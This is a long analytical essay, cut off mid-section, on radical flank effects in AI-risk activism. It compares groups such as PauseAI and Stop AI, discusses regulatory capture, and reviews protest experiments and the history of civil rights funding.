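# Radical Flank Effects and Who Benefits from Strong Warnings in AI Regulation

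## What a radical flank is and who warns about AI

A radical flank is the part of a movement whose claims, demands or tactics outsiders see as more extreme than the rest. The moderates are the groups that share its cause but ask for less or keep to accepted methods. A radical flank effect is a gain or loss that the radicals cause for the moderates. Jo Freeman, a political scientist, wrote of a "radical flank" in the American women's movement in 1975, and the sociologist Herbert Haines later named the effect while studying the civil rights and Black Power movements. In *Radical Flank Effects*, Haines describes a process involving radicals, moderates and outside audiences, who judge how legitimate the other two are.

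Radicals sometimes help the moderates in their movement, which is called a positive radical flank effect. *Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?* (Chenoweth and Schock, 2015) collects examples from earlier research, including one from the American labour movement. Unions' demands for collective bargaining and an eight-hour day became negotiable only after more radical socialist labour organisations had mobilised in the early twentieth century. The common explanation is that employers became more willing to deal with the ordinary unions because they seemed reasonable compared with the socialists.

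Radicals can also hurt moderates, which is called a negative radical flank effect. *The Radical Flank* (Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, 2024) cites a study of the anti-austerity protests in Barcelona, where an unexpected riot reduced support for the movement. Radicals may provoke repression against everyone, discourage ordinary people from taking part, or drive away allies. Chenoweth and Schock point out that a flank can both help and harm the same campaign. An armed group might protect marchers from the police while scaring other marchers away, and the two effects could cancel out. A finding of no overall effect therefore does not show that the radicals made no difference.

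Similar questions now apply to artificial intelligence. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems. In May the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, signed it. Protest groups formed, and legislators took up the subject. Critics who call the warnings "alarmist" accused the AI companies of using fear to obtain rules that suit them.

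### Three ways of being extreme

People who call an AI campaigner extreme may be referring to the campaigner's claims, demands or tactics. The claim might be that AI may kill everyone, the demand might be to stop development altogether, and the tactics might range from blocking a doorway to arson. Chenoweth and Schock use similar criteria to distinguish radicals from moderates. They rank violent action as more radical than nonviolent direct action, and direct action as more radical than conventional politics. They also rank revolution as a more radical goal than reform. Their third criterion covers rhetoric, ideology and willingness to compromise.

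That last criterion fits AI badly, because a forecast of catastrophe is different from violent or uncompromising talk. Someone can expect extinction, say so calmly and accept a modest bill. In 2025, for example, the Center for AI Safety hired the podcast host John Sherman as its director of public engagement. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* recounts that the centre soon parted ways with Sherman, who turned out to have called burning down AI labs the "proper reaction" to the risks. The centre had itself published the statement on extinction, so it is unlikely to have objected to the claim that AI could cause extinction.

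PauseAI, an international volunteer network founded in 2023 by the Dutch entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma, makes an extreme demand but uses moderate tactics. It warns that AI may end humanity and wants to "globally halt frontier AI development" until people know how to do it safely and under democratic control. PauseAI (2024) called for a treaty among all members of the United Nations, an agency modelled on the one that oversees nuclear energy, and a ban on training general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, unless their safety is guaranteed. Every leading model of 2026 is far more powerful than GPT-4.

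PauseAI's protesters, however, pledge under its code of conduct to obey the law, cooperate with the police and refrain from verbal and physical aggression. The group tells members that because others often dismiss their concerns as crazy, "we need to be extra careful to not look crazy". Its events are much like those of other campaigns. In November 2026 hundreds of people marched with it from the BBC's London offices to Downing Street, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi*. About 90 had gathered at the Brandenburg Gate three weeks earlier, by PauseAI Deutschland's count in *Vor dem Digital-Gipfel* (2026).

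Whether PauseAI is a radical flank depends on which groups it is compared with and who is judging. It is radical compared with a think tank that wants companies to report accidents, but moderate compared with people who chain doors shut. Audiences also change their minds about what is extreme. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most cognitive tasks, until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that the signatories included Prince Harry, the former Trump strategist Steve Bannon and Hinton, a pioneer of the field. In a poll that accompanied the statement, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, 64% of Americans took a similar view. A sponsor's own poll is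 weak evidence, but the list of signatories shows that a very large demand can be made through conventional means.

Chenoweth and Schock confine their study to armed groups. In both of their experiments, Dasch and colleagues made the radicals' methods more extreme but kept their demands the same. Because both studies concern radical methods, their findings apply more safely to a blockade of OpenAI than to a scientist who tells a committee that AI may kill everyone.

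### The people who warn, and their opponents

Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded Stop AI in 2024 after a quarrel over tactics. They had taken part in PauseAI and wanted to break the law in protest. Holly Elmore, who leads the separate organisation PauseAI US, told Fortune, "I kicked them out" (Goldman, 2026, *Pause AI and Stop AI*). Stop AI's demands are also more radical than PauseAI's.

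Stop AI's proposal calls on governments to ban smarter-than-human AI permanently and to destroy every model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, roughly what GPT-4 took. The group would then lower the limit to 10¹², a ten-trillionth of that amount, and would rather do so quickly, at some risk to infrastructure, than slowly. It plans to achieve this by drawing 3.5% of the population into peaceful protest. That figure comes from the research Chenoweth is known for, which studied campaigns to overthrow governments, a different goal from banning a technology.

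In the meantime, the group blocks doors. An organiser said in *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* (2024) that a few people at a gate could be "a thorn in OpenAI's side" and draw public attention, but that stopping development would need many other communities. Police arrested three of the group's protesters, including Reichstadter, at OpenAI's doors in February 2025. IBTimes UK's *Regain Your Humanity* (2026) reported that Wynd Kaufmyn, a 69-year-old activist, went to jail in August 2026 for locking the company's doors. ynet's *הראשונה בעולם* (2026) reported that she was sentenced to 14 days and that the jury did not accept that fear of superhuman AI justified the offence.

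Both groups forbid violence, and both have had to distance themselves from people accused of threatening or attempting it. In November 2025 OpenAI told staff at its headquarters to shelter in place after callers warned the police that Kirchner had threatened to murder people at its offices. Stop AI denounced Kirchner, who had allegedly assaulted a colleague and renounced nonviolence, and said it had alerted the authorities and the AI companies. In April 2026 someone tried to firebomb Altman's home. The 20-year-old accused of the attack had written 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server, none of which explicitly called for violence, according to the group. He had also asked on Stop AI's forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and was told it would. Both groups condemned the attack and said he had never been a member.

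Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes a newsletter critical of AI "panic", told Goldman that nobody should be surprised if talk of imminent extinction drives someone to extreme action. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, replied in effect that it is easy to lump very different groups together, and that ignoring people's concerns can itself feed resentment. Two incidents cannot settle whether extreme claims lead to extreme tactics. Stop AI does use the reasoning that worries Weiss-Blatt, arguing in its proposal that criminal records will not matter if everyone is dead. PauseAI shares the fear but expels people for acting on that logic. Believing that extinction is imminent gives someone a reason to break the law, but whether they do depends a good deal on their group's rules.

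Most people who issue strong warnings, meaning public claims that a technology may cause catastrophe, never take part in a blockade. ControlAI, which grew out of the AI startup Conjecture, buys advertising and has persuaded British members of parliament to sign a statement on extinction risk, but it holds no demonstrations. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the most extreme claim, as the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests. On the book's website, *March to Stop Superintelligence* asks readers to pledge to march in Washington for a treaty banning superintelligence. The march will happen only if 100,000 people sign up, because a small one "can send the wrong message". Some warnings come from inside AI companies. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* describes how Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, quit and warned that AI could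 wipe out humanity in the near future, after which PauseAI volunteers called an emergency protest.

| Who | Claim | Demand | Tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop AI | AI will probably cause extinction | Permanent ban; destroy existing general-purpose models | Blockades and other nonviolent lawbreaking |
| PauseAI | AI may cause extinction | Global halt until development is safe and under democratic control | Lawful protest, lobbying |
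| ControlAI | AI may cause extinction | Binding limits on the most powerful systems | Advertising, meetings with legislators |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone | Treaty banning it | A book, a conditional march |
| Worried company employees | Catastrophe is possible, perhaps soon | From stronger safeguards to a halt | Resignations, public statements |
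| Company heads who warn, such as Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei | AI could cause extinction | Rules under which their companies go on building | Statements, testimony, lobbying |
| Opponents of regulation, such as David Sacks and Marc Andreessen | The warnings are exaggerated | Few rules, preferably federal ones | Public office, campaign money |

Altman and the protesters who lock his company's doors have made similar claims, and Stop AI even builds its case on what company leaders admit about extinction. They differ in their tactics and demands, and the demands determine whether the company stays in business. People at the same company can also take different positions. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* lists OpenAI's Greg Brockman among the backers of Leading the Future, a political network with more than $100 million to support candidates aligned with its "pro-AI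 agenda". Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that Andreessen co-founded, is another backer. Sacks, also a venture capitalist, became President Trump's AI adviser in 2025 and has accused Anthropic of using fear to seek regulatory capture.

By autumn 2026 the demand to stop had spread beyond people who worry mainly about extinction. *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that thirteen students occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours in August. In October a new organisation, Irreplaceable, called a walkout in 50 American cities for a freeze on AI development. Its founders come from climate activism, civil rights organisations and national unions, according to KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026). Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists a nurses' union and the Women's March among the partners. Despite the coalition's breadth,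 only about two dozen people turned up outside OpenAI's San Francisco office.

### Regulatory capture, and the chain from warning to gain

Regulatory capture happens when an industry or firm steers the writing or enforcement of regulation to serve itself against the public interest. The economist George Stigler made the classic argument for the idea in 1971, claiming that industries generally acquire the regulation that governs them and shape it for their own benefit. In arguments about AI, people often use the term to mean something weaker.

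Suppose a state requires every developer of large AI models to publish a safety plan and report accidents. A company that already does both pays almost nothing to comply, while a newcomer has to hire people. The rule favours the established company, but it isn't regulatory capture if legislators wrote it to prevent accidents and the company had no part in it. Now suppose the company testifies for the bill because its staff think AI is dangerous, and its finance department notices the advantage. The company sincerely supports a rule that also helps it. Capture begins when the company persuades the drafters to add, say, a costly certificate that does little for safety and that only its own laboratories can obtain.

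A sincere firm can still contribute to regulatory capture. If it believes that only careful people should build AI, and counts itself among them, it may push harder for that certificate than a cynical firm would. A cynical firm may also back a good law, so proof of a firm's motives is not proof of capture. The definition of capture also covers firms that lobby to gut a law or to keep regulators from enforcing it, which critics of AI warnings mention less often.

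The accusation against the companies links a strong warning to a change in policy, and that change to someone's gain. It is hard to show from dates alone that the warning caused the change, since legislators were also hearing about deepfakes, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills. Better evidence would be what a bill's sponsors said and wrote at the time, or whether similar places that heard fewer warnings passed similar laws. Radical flanks could affect whether warnings change policy, because a group like Stop AI might make a modest bill look reasonable or might discredit everyone who supports it.

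Showing that the policy produced a gain requires knowing which firms fall above the law's threshold, what compliance costs them, and whether smaller rivals lose customers or never start. Some critics infer from the gain that the warning was meant to produce it. That inference needs separate evidence, such as internal documents or a record of what the person who gave the warning said about AI before there was anything to sell.

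## How radicals change public support for moderates

A group like Stop AI can help or hurt organisations that ask for modest AI rules, depending partly on how people outside the movement react when they hear about both. Researchers have studied these reactions mainly with climate and animal rights groups. Radicals usually lose public support, and moderates sometimes gain a little by comparison, though the largest experiment found no such gain.

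### From comparison to support

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, describe how radical groups could help moderates. When someone learns about a group that blocks roads or damages property and then reads about another that marches and lobbies, the second group's methods look milder than they would have on their own. Psychologists call this a contrast effect. People like to think of themselves as reasonable and tend to identify with others who resemble them, so the person now feels closer to the moderate group. Researchers usually measure identification, or how far someone feels similar to or part of an activist group, by asking how strongly people agree with statements such as "I feel similar to the protesters". Someone who identifies with a group is more willing to sign its petitions, give it money or join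 its marches.

In the rival account, radicals change how people see the whole movement. Someone who has read about smashed windows may lump together every group with the same cause, so the marchers seem more extreme than they would have alone. That person then identifies less with the marchers and so supports them less. Psychologists call this assimilation, or in ordinary language, guilt by association.

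Contrast and assimilation can occur in the same person, and timing may decide which is stronger. Simpson and colleagues suggest that reading about two groups back to back invites a comparison. Someone who hears about a riot in March and a petition in June may be left with only a vague dislike of the movement. Moderates can encourage contrast by publicly distancing themselves from the radicals, while opponents can encourage assimilation by insisting that the two are one group.

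The radicals themselves lose support. In *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements*, an early version of a paper published in 2020, Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff tested reactions to animal rights, Black Lives Matter and anti-Trump protests. Extreme tactics lowered support for the cause, which the researchers attributed to people identifying less with the movement. The later version reports six experiments and adds anti-abortion protest, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. The researchers also found that self-described activists were willing to use extreme tactics because they expected those tactics to win public support. They called the problem the activist's dilemma, because actions that get a movement noticed also tend to make it less popular.

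### Experiments with invented groups

Simpson and colleagues ran an experiment on animal rights with 1,116 Americans, split equally among Republicans, Democrats and independents. Each participant read about two groups. The researchers varied the first group's demands and tactics. It wanted either better conditions on farms or a complete end to eating animals. Its activists either held peaceful marches and teach-ins, or they blocked traffic, kept people out of meat companies' offices and doused delivery trucks with blood and entrails, and some advocated violence. Participants always read that the second group, the moderate People Against Cruelty to Animals, held demonstrations with chants and speeches outside factory farms.

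A further experiment with 1,656 people applied the same design to climate change. The radical demand was an end to all fossil fuels within a year, and the radical tactics included damaging fossil fuel companies' property and throwing stones at their employees' cars.

Support for the moderate animal rights group averaged 5.25 on a seven-point scale among people who had read about radical tactics and 5.01 among the other readers. For the moderate climate group, the averages were 73.2 and 69.3 out of 100. Both gaps are about 0.14 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers spread around the average). If one person were picked at random from each set of readers, the one who had read about radical tactics would be more supportive about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if the tactics made no difference. In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics lowered support for the group that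 used them by 0.95 points, about four times the moderates' gain.

As the contrast account predicts, people who read about radical tactics rated the moderates' own tactics as less radical and identified with the moderates more, by a little under 0.2 standard deviations. But the researchers measured these intermediate steps without manipulating them, so some participants may have identified with the group because they already supported it. The climate experiment also showed a hint of assimilation, because the remaining effect of radical tactics on support for the moderate group turned negative once the researchers accounted for how popular participants thought the group was.

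Every participant in these experiments read about another group, either radical or peaceful. The results therefore show that moderates get more support when the other group is violent than when it is peaceful, but they leave open whether moderates would get more support if there were no other group.

Support for the moderate group was almost the same whether or not the other group's demands were radical. It differed by roughly 0.04 points out of seven in the animal rights experiment and by half a point out of 100 in the climate one. Simpson and colleagues conclude that tactics drive the effect. They suspect that outsiders give more weight to what a group has done than to its stated aims, which it can tailor to the public.

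However, the difference in radicalism was larger for tactics than for demands. Participants in the climate experiment rated the violent tactics 46 points more radical than the peaceful ones on a 100-point scale, but rated the one-year ban on fossil fuels only 26 points more radical than a 15-year phase-out. The animal rights experiment had a similar imbalance. An effect of demands would therefore have been harder to detect even if demands worked exactly as tactics do. Participants did notice the demands, because in the animal rights experiment a radical demand reduced support for the group that made it by 1.93 points, twice as much as radical tactics did. The evidence is therefore fairly good that radical demands help moderates less than radical tactics do, but weaker that radical demands don't help at all.

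Radical demands may cancel the benefit of radical tactics. When the radical animal rights group made moderate demands, its extreme tactics raised support for the moderate group by 0.42 points. When its demands were radical too, the rise was only 0.05 points. In the climate experiment, support rose by 5.1 points out of 100 when the radical group's demands were moderate and by 2.6 when they were radical. Neither difference was statistically significant, so chance could explain both. If the pattern is real, it matters because groups that break the law often also demand more than moderates do.

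Dasch and colleagues planned and ran their two experiments before Simpson and colleagues had published. In the British experiment, 485 people read an invented newspaper article about a university that had cut back on sustainable catering. Some read that two groups, PlanetVeg and SuperGreens, had both protested peacefully. Others read the same account of PlanetVeg, but were told that SuperGreens harassed people who would not sign its petition and that its demonstration injured a security guard. The researchers measured support by asking people whether they would join a group's protests, give it money or share its posts. Support for PlanetVeg averaged 4.12 out of seven when SuperGreens was violent and 3.36 when it was peaceful. The difference is half a standard deviation, more than three times the gain in either of Simpson's experiments. Identification with PlanetVeg also rose, by 0.31 standard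 deviations, although the published table seems to have two of the averages in the wrong columns.

British readers rated PlanetVeg as slightly more extreme when SuperGreens was violent. This does not fit the first step of the contrast account, in which a violent group makes moderates look milder. In the American experiment, the violent group barely changed how extreme the moderates seemed. Dasch and colleagues draw on a somewhat different idea, that people sort groups into "us" and "them". On that view, people might move closer to PlanetVeg to distance themselves from SuperGreens, without changing their opinion of what PlanetVeg does.

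The American experiment gave a different result. Its 455 participants read about two groups campaigning against fracking. Support for the moderates averaged 3.83 beside a violent group and 3.56 beside a peaceful one, a difference of 0.16 standard deviations that could easily be chance. Support for the radicals changed clearly, averaging 2.70 when both groups were violent and 1.91 when the same violent group appeared beside a peaceful one. Dasch and colleagues suggest that the results may differ partly because the American article said the two groups had split over tactics, while the British article gave them no shared past.

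Prior sympathy for the cause may also affect how much moderates gain from radicals. Among Americans with strong environmental views, the moderate group gained about half a point from the presence of radicals, while among those with weak environmental views it gained nothing. This difference was not statistically significant, so the experiment only hints that sympathy matters. If it does, that would help explain the larger British effect, because only 6.8% of the British sample scored at or below the midpoint of the sympathy scale. However, Simpson and colleagues found that Republicans and Democrats responded to the radical flank in much the same way.

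Both of Dasch's experiments had small samples for effects of this size. Kane (2025), in *Replication of The Radical Flank*, repeated the British experiment with 127 Americans and found no effect on support for the moderates (0.03 standard deviations) or on identification with them. With so few participants, the margin of error is about 0.35 standard deviations either way, so the result casts doubt on a gain of 0.50 among Americans but is compatible with a gain of 0.14. Kane calculated in an earlier plan that reliably detecting the smaller American effect would take 615 people in each group, compared with the roughly 150 that Dasch and colleagues had.

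A French experiment provides the strongest single piece of evidence against a general positive flank effect. In *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, Fuller and colleagues (2025) surveyed a representative sample of 8,001 French citizens. Participants either saw a peaceful march, the occupation of an office building, a blockade of public transport or damage to infrastructure, or were in a control group. Extreme actions lowered support for the group responsible, willingness to join the climate movement and support for policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies, with larger losses for more extreme actions. Support for a more moderate climate group did not rise. Sample size does not explain this null result. If the researchers divided people evenly among the five conditions, each had about 1,600 participants, enough to detect a gain of 0.14 standard deviations.

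### Surveys and comments around real protests

People in these experiments react within minutes to groups they have never heard of. *Just Stop Oil November 2022 Polling* (Ozden and Ostarek, 2023) examines reactions to a real campaign. Just Stop Oil, a British group that demanded an end to new oil and gas licences, blockaded the M25 motorway around London from 7 to 11 November 2022. The pollster YouGov surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,741 people on 4 November and 1,415 of them again between 14 and 21 November. The study used Friends of the Earth, a long-established environmental charity, as the moderate group.

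People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, which Energy Monitor reported as an example of the radical flank effect. The change was not large. In their review of the field, *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience*, Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026) say that surveys like this one, conducted around real events, give very small support to the flank effect.

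The researchers questioned the same people twice, which kept them from mistaking a change in who answered for a change of mind, but they could not observe what would have happened without the blockade. The United Nations climate conference in Egypt opened on 6 November, two days after the first survey, and filled the news during the same fortnight. People who noticed Just Stop Oil more may have been following the news more closely, and so may have seen more about climate change in general. Answering the first survey's questions about both groups could also have made people pay attention to them afterwards. The 326 people who dropped out may have reacted differently from those who stayed, and a gain measured within ten days of the blockade may not have lasted.

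*Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes* (Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues, 2026) tracked German opinion through 2,376 news articles and 225,121 readers' comments. It compared Fridays for Future, the movement behind the school climate strikes, with Last Generation, whose members blocked roads and vandalised buildings and artworks. A language model rated how favourable each text was to Fridays for Future, and the researchers checked a sample of its ratings against those of human readers. They then tested whether texts were more favourable to Fridays for Future after 30 days of heavy coverage of Last Generation than after 30 days of heavy coverage of Fridays for Future itself.

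The radical group Last Generation seems to have helped the more moderate Fridays for Future among likely sympathisers and hurt it among likely opponents. On a left-leaning news site, ten more articles about Last Generation in the past month raised the odds of a more favourable comment about Fridays for Future by 7%, whereas ten more articles about Fridays for Future lowered them by 10%. On a right-leaning site, ten more articles about Last Generation lowered the odds by 5%, and ten more about Fridays for Future raised them by 4%. Nearly all the comments came from two websites, *Zeit* and *Welt*, and people who comment on news stories are hardly typical of the public, so the size of these effects in the whole population could be quite different.

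In the news articles, the moderates of Fridays for Future benefited only in relative terms. Journalists' treatment of the group became less favourable after a month of heavy coverage of it, but did not change after a month of heavy coverage of the radical group Last Generation. The researchers attributed this to fatigue. None of the gains lasted. Over the longer run, even on the left-leaning site, where readers were sympathetic, 100 more articles about Fridays for Future raised the odds of a favourable comment by 14%, compared with 7% for 100 more articles about Last Generation.

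### Four kinds of support

Some of the disagreement between these studies arises because they measured support for different things. A person can dislike the protesters on the motorway, think better of Friends of the Earth, worry about the climate as much as before and still oppose a ban on new oil licences. Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff mostly measured whether extreme tactics reduced support for the people who used them, while Simpson and colleagues measured whether those tactics increased support for moderate groups. The findings are compatible, and Simpson and colleagues found both effects.

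| Experiment | Support for the radicals | Support for the moderates | Support for the wider movement or cause | Support for policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simpson and colleagues, US, 2,772 people | Fell | Rose by 0.14 standard deviations in both experiments | No change | No change |
| Dasch and colleagues, UK, 485 people | Fell | Rose by 0.50 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Dasch and colleagues, US, 455 people | Fell | Rose by 0.16, possibly by chance | No change | Not reported |
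| Kane, US, 127 people | Not reported | No change | Not reported | Not reported |
| Fuller and colleagues, France, 8,001 people | Fell | No gain | Fell | Fell |

Researchers have consistently found that radicals lose public support for themselves. Berglund and colleagues found that only 16% of the British public had a favourable view of Just Stop Oil, with 33% of Labour voters and 4% of Conservative voters viewing it favourably. Whether the damage spreads to the cause is less clear. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two studies by Nylund and colleagues, with 178 Australian students and 511 British adults. Participants read about either a peaceful rally or activists who blockaded a property and spray-painted it. The extreme protesters alienated people, but the researchers found no sign that they reduced support for the climate movement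 or for climate action.

*Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects*, a British trial, used real news coverage instead of invented stories. Researchers randomly selected 100 mainstream articles about disruptive environmental protests, with more widely read articles more likely to be chosen. They showed each article to about 26 people and compared the 2,573 readers with 649 people who had read nothing. Readers became more likely to treat the environment as an important issue, but this doesn't tell us whether any moderate group benefited.

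The French experiment is the exception, finding lower support for both the movement and policy. It had almost five times as many participants as Simpson's climate experiment, so it could detect smaller losses. Mayrhofer and colleagues suggest that experiments of this kind may also find losses because people reading about an unfamiliar group may mostly feel annoyance, which can fade as they get used to the protests. This fading is plausible, but few studies have followed the same people long enough to confirm it.

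Opinion on policy can also move for reasons that have little to do with protesters. Berglund and colleagues tracked British views on banning new oil and gas licences, which was Just Stop Oil's central demand. More people supported a ban than opposed it in May 2023, but opponents outnumbered supporters by July, and supporters led again by February 2025. The shift came mainly from Conservative voters. Berglund and colleagues think these voters were moved by Conservative ministers, who were arguing at the time that new licences would make Britain less dependent on imported energy. When the researchers asked 250 people about Just Stop Oil in the summer of 2023, 83% had heard of the group, but only 17 people could describe its demand with reasonable accuracy. This makes it unlikely that the demand itself turned voters against a ban.

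Grant Shapps, then energy secretary, called the Labour Party the "political wing of Just Stop Oil", plainly trying to turn the radicals' unpopularity against a more moderate rival. Simpson and colleagues warn that opponents who manage this could shrink or even reverse the benefit to moderates. None of the experiments included such an opponent.

### Whether the effect carries over to AI

No experiment published by early December 2026 appears to have tested a radical flank effect with AI groups. Researchers have run experiments on AI risk messages, for example to find out whether warnings of catastrophe distract people from present harms, but those measure how a message affects its audience, not whether one organisation gains or loses because another exists. Any answer for AI therefore has to rely on research about climate and animal rights groups, which is weak evidence about AI.

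The tactics in these experiments are the easiest part to compare with AI protests. The radical animal rights activists in Simpson's experiment kept people out of meat companies' offices, much as Stop AI's members have locked OpenAI's doors. They also threw blood on trucks and in some cases advocated violence, which Stop AI forbids. The French study included an occupation of an office building, which resembles the students' sit-in at OpenAI's Washington office. If AI is like climate, such actions probably make the protesters less popular and might slightly raise support for organisations that lobby politely for safety rules, though the French result is a reason to expect no increase.

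Most of the radicalism in the AI debate lies in demands and claims. PauseAI, for example, campaigns lawfully for a global halt. In Simpson's experiments, demands of that kind did not measurably help moderates, and they greatly reduced support for the groups that made them. If the result holds for AI, PauseAI does little to make a bill on accident reporting more popular. Stop AI both breaks the law and demands a permanent ban, and in Simpson's data the combination of radical tactics and radical demands brought moderates the smallest gains.

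The comparison with AI may not hold. Most people have some idea of what giving up meat or petrol would involve and can judge a demand against it. Far fewer know what a normal AI law looks like, so a call for a total ban might make a licensing scheme seem moderate. Nobody has tested this conjecture. The Just Stop Oil survey points the other way, because it suggests that the public may learn that a group blocks doors without learning what it wants.

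None of these experiments isolated the effect of an extreme claim. Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff counted inflammatory rhetoric among extreme tactics, but that does not cover a sober forecast of extinction. Under the contrast account, moderates must also be visibly different from radicals, and on extinction they often are not. The Center for AI Safety, PauseAI and Stop AI have all warned of it, so if the public finds the claim absurd, all three are likely to lose support. A group that campaigns only on chatbots' effects on children might look sensible by comparison, or people might lump it in with the others.

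Outsiders also have to see the groups as part of one movement. Simpson and colleagues note that ordinary people draw the boundaries of such categories loosely, and suggest that radicals might affect groups in neighbouring movements too. If onlookers place Altman, who has also warned of extinction, in the same camp as the people locking his company's doors, the contrast could make the company's proposals look moderate. But they may well see him as a businessman and those people as his opponents, in which case the comparison would work differently or not at all.

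German readers split between left and right because climate activism in Germany is associated with one political side. Campaigners on AI have supporters on both sides, as the signatures for a ban on superintelligence showed, so researchers can't yet use party as a stand-in for sympathy towards them and would have to ask people directly. Sympathies may also shift if opponents succeed in linking lawful campaigners to threats and attacks on AI executives.

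A fairly simple experiment could directly test whether radical AI groups change support for moderate ones. All participants would read the same description of a moderate organisation, such as a think tank that wants companies to report accidents. Some would first read about another AI group, whose claims, demands and tactics the researchers would vary separately. Others would read about no second group, a control that most earlier experiments on invented groups lacked. Participants would then rate each group they had read about, their own concern about AI, and a particular bill. Detecting a gain as small as the one Simpson and colleagues found would take about 800 participants per condition.

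## How radicals change moderates' funding and bargaining power

Radicals can also affect moderates through donors and governments. A foundation worried about riots may give money to a lawful group, and a government facing disruption may offer that group a deal, even if public opinion hardly changes. The main evidence on donors comes from a study of the American civil rights movement. The evidence on governments covers many more countries, but most of it concerns armed uprisings.

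### Who paid for the civil rights movement

Haines, in *Black Radicals and the Civil Rights Mainstream, 1954-1970*, argued that Black militants did more to help the civil rights cause in the 1960s than to hurt it, contrary to the common view that they frightened white supporters away. His main test was whether outside donations to moderate organisations rose or fell as militancy grew. A rise would suggest that militancy had made the moderates more attractive to donors.

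Haines called this outside money "exogenous income". It came from individuals, churches, labour unions, foundations, corporations, the government and groups such as fraternal societies. He gathered figures from 1952 to 1970 for seven organisations, which he ranked from moderate to radical. The National Urban League, which worked on job training and housing, was the most moderate. After it, he placed the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), the legal defence fund that grew out of it, the Southern Regional Council, and Martin Luther King's Southern Christian Leadership Conference (SCLC). The Congress of Racial Equality (CORE) and the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC) were the most radical.

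The moderates' outside income generally rose from 1957, and the movement's total grew sharply during the 1960s. SNCC and CORE generally lost income after 1965. Because the total grew, the moderates must have received new money as well as any donations the radicals lost. Haines concluded that the radicals had increased the moderates' funding.

The figures are shaky, however. Morgan (1990), reviewing the book in *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions*, points out that 46% of the income data were estimated or missing. She also objects that Haines credited the Black Muslims and the Black Panthers with making moderates more acceptable but left both out of his income analysis. Most of the money, and so most of the gain, went to the Urban League, the most moderate group. In a chart from *Organizational Issues* (2014), a set of University of Wisconsin lecture slides, the groups' funding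 reaches $16 million a year with the Urban League included but only $3.5 million without it.

Haines found that support rose among all types of donor. The clearest record of donors' motives comes from the Ford Foundation, then the largest in the world. Between 1965 and 1970, grants relating to African Americans grew from 2.5% to 40% of its domestic programme spending, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center. The Urban League received by far the most, just over $4 million a year by 1970, while SNCC never received anything. Christopher Edley, Ford's first Black programme officer, visited SNCC, CORE and the SCLC in 1965 and judged that none could reliably lead the movement. His report suggested that the foundation could be a moderating influence and reduce the role of "the man in the street". When riots peaked in 1967, Ford's staff tried to strengthen the movement's moderates, much as Haines's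 theory predicts.

Some individual donors also moved from radicals to moderates. JTA's *Militant Negro Groups Lose Jewish Support; Charged with Anti-Semitism* reported that Joseph Willen, an executive at a New York federation of Jewish charities, had "switched" his support to the Urban League and another fund. But Willen was reacting to antisemitic remarks by a CORE member, whom CORE later expelled. His reason for leaving was specific to CORE, so it is weak evidence of how donors saw militancy in general.

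Other changes could explain much of the rise. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 gave donors a law to help enforce, which was one of Edley's arguments for giving more. In 1966 the Ford Foundation replaced a president who was wary of civil rights with McGeorge Bundy, who called full equality the country's most urgent domestic concern. The Economic Opportunity Act of 1964 put federal money into job training, the Urban League's field. Since Haines counted government money as outside income, this money could have raised the moderates' totals even if no official was responding to militants.

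According to University of Wisconsin slides, the sociologists Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert compared newspaper records of protests with funding data and found that mobilisation came before outside money. Donors were therefore responding to the movement, but they may have been responding to peaceful marches as much as to militants. Distinguishing the two effects would require records of what particular donors gave before and after particular events, and why. The Ford Foundation's files provide such records for one donor.

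### Money that changes a movement's aims

Moderates who gain money may also have to change what they ask for. In *The Price of Civil Rights*, the political scientist Megan Ming Francis describes a case from the 1920s and 1930s, when wealthy donors still considered the NAACP too radical. She uses the term "movement capture" for private funders using a vulnerable organisation's need for money to influence its agenda. Her idea draws on theories of regulatory capture, including Stigler's.

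The NAACP's priority at the time was stopping lynching and mob violence. In 1922 the House of Representatives passed an anti-lynching bill that the NAACP had sponsored, but it died in the Senate. The following year the NAACP won a Supreme Court case, *Moore v. Dempsey*, for Black men whom an Arkansas court had sentenced to death in a trial dominated by a mob. The Garland Fund, a left-wing foundation built on Charles Garland's inheritance, spent about $3,400 on publicity for the anti-lynching bill. Garland had told its directors not to control how recipients used their grants.

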